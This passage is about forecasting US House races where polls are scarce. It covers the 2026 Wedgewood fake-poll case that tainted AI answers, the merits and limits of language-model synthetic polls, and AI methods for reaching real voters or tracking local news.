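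A forecast that depends on published polls has nothing to use in an unpolled district, and it can go badly wrong when the only poll is false. On 20 October 2026, a firm called Wedgewood Polls admitted that it had invented most of its data. Innovating for the Public Good had been monitoring seven AI services across 63 competitive races, and its report, *FAKE POLLS, MISLEADING AI ANSWERS* (2026), found that Wedgewood's numbers had reached their answers about 15 of them. The fake polls also fooled human forecasters, and Decision Desk HQ had to remove 17 Wedgewood polls from its averages. FiftyPlusOne exposed the firm after examining its raw data.

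### Synthetic polls in unpolled districts

Since a synthetic poll costs almost nothing, a forecaster could run one in all 435 districts every week. Parikh and colleagues list places with few polls among the settings where language models might be most useful. A model may also contain information about combinations of traits that a national survey is too small to measure, such as how older Vietnamese Americans in Orange County tend to vote. And a forecaster could give the model news about the local candidates, which MRP cannot use.

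FiftyPlusOne's *Why 50+1 isn't collecting "synthetic polls"* (2026) objects in principle that synthetic polls predict what people would say instead of asking them what they think. It also raises statistical objections. An averaging model can estimate the sampling error of a real poll, but going from 500 simulated voters to 50,000 only produces more draws from the model that generates them. Synthetic polls are also likely to share errors because they come from similar models and similar text. If they draw on real polls, and pollsters begin to mix in synthetic answers, each kind of poll will be partly derived from the other. FiftyPlusOne therefore excludes synthetic polls and surveys that combine real and simulated respondents. Decision Desk HQ also requires real respondents.

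As with MRP estimates, a forecaster could still use a synthetic poll outside the polling average, as a separate forecast with its own measured error. Morris, who wrote the policy, thinks very accurate simulation may arrive soon.

How much a synthetic poll improves a forecast depends partly on how closely their errors are correlated. Verasight's typical error of 8.3 points is about the same as the 8 points assumed earlier for a forecast without district polls. If the two errors were independent, combining them would cut the error to 5.8 points, close to the roughly 5.1 points from adding one real poll instead. But both depend heavily on the last presidential vote. If their errors had a correlation of 0.8, which is only a guess, the combination would have an error of 7.7 points.

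Forecasters most need help in districts where something unusual is happening. A language model can't account for voters in one Texas district turning against a candidate unless someone has written about it. If nobody has, its simulated voters will behave like similar people elsewhere, which is the same assumption behind MRP and fundamentals-based forecasts.

### Using AI to reach real people

AI might add more by collecting evidence about actual voters. *PoSSUM* (2025) describes a system that finds social-media users and has a language model infer from their posts how each would answer a survey. The researchers ran it during the 2024 presidential election. They argue that a substitute for polling must be able to capture new information, and posts written during a campaign can at least contain it. People who post about politics are unusual, though, so the method needs quotas and weighting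 to make the sample resemble the electorate. It would also be hard to find several hundred identifiable users in one House district.

An AI system that interviews voters by phone could reduce the cost that keeps pollsters out of House districts by making 25,000 calls cheaper. There is little public evidence yet on how well this works in elections. People who refuse to talk to a human pollster might refuse a machine even more often, and polls in every district would share the resulting error. But by the earlier calculations, a first poll is worth having even with a shared error of 6 points.

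Software could also gather local news, though nobody seems to have tested this in House races. Handicappers can't follow 435 campaigns closely, but software could read every local paper and campaign filing each day. In Nevada's 2nd district, it could have noticed the Republican nominee's late financial disclosures without waiting for national coverage. The forecaster would still have to estimate how many votes a candidate loses over such a story, with few past cases to learn from.
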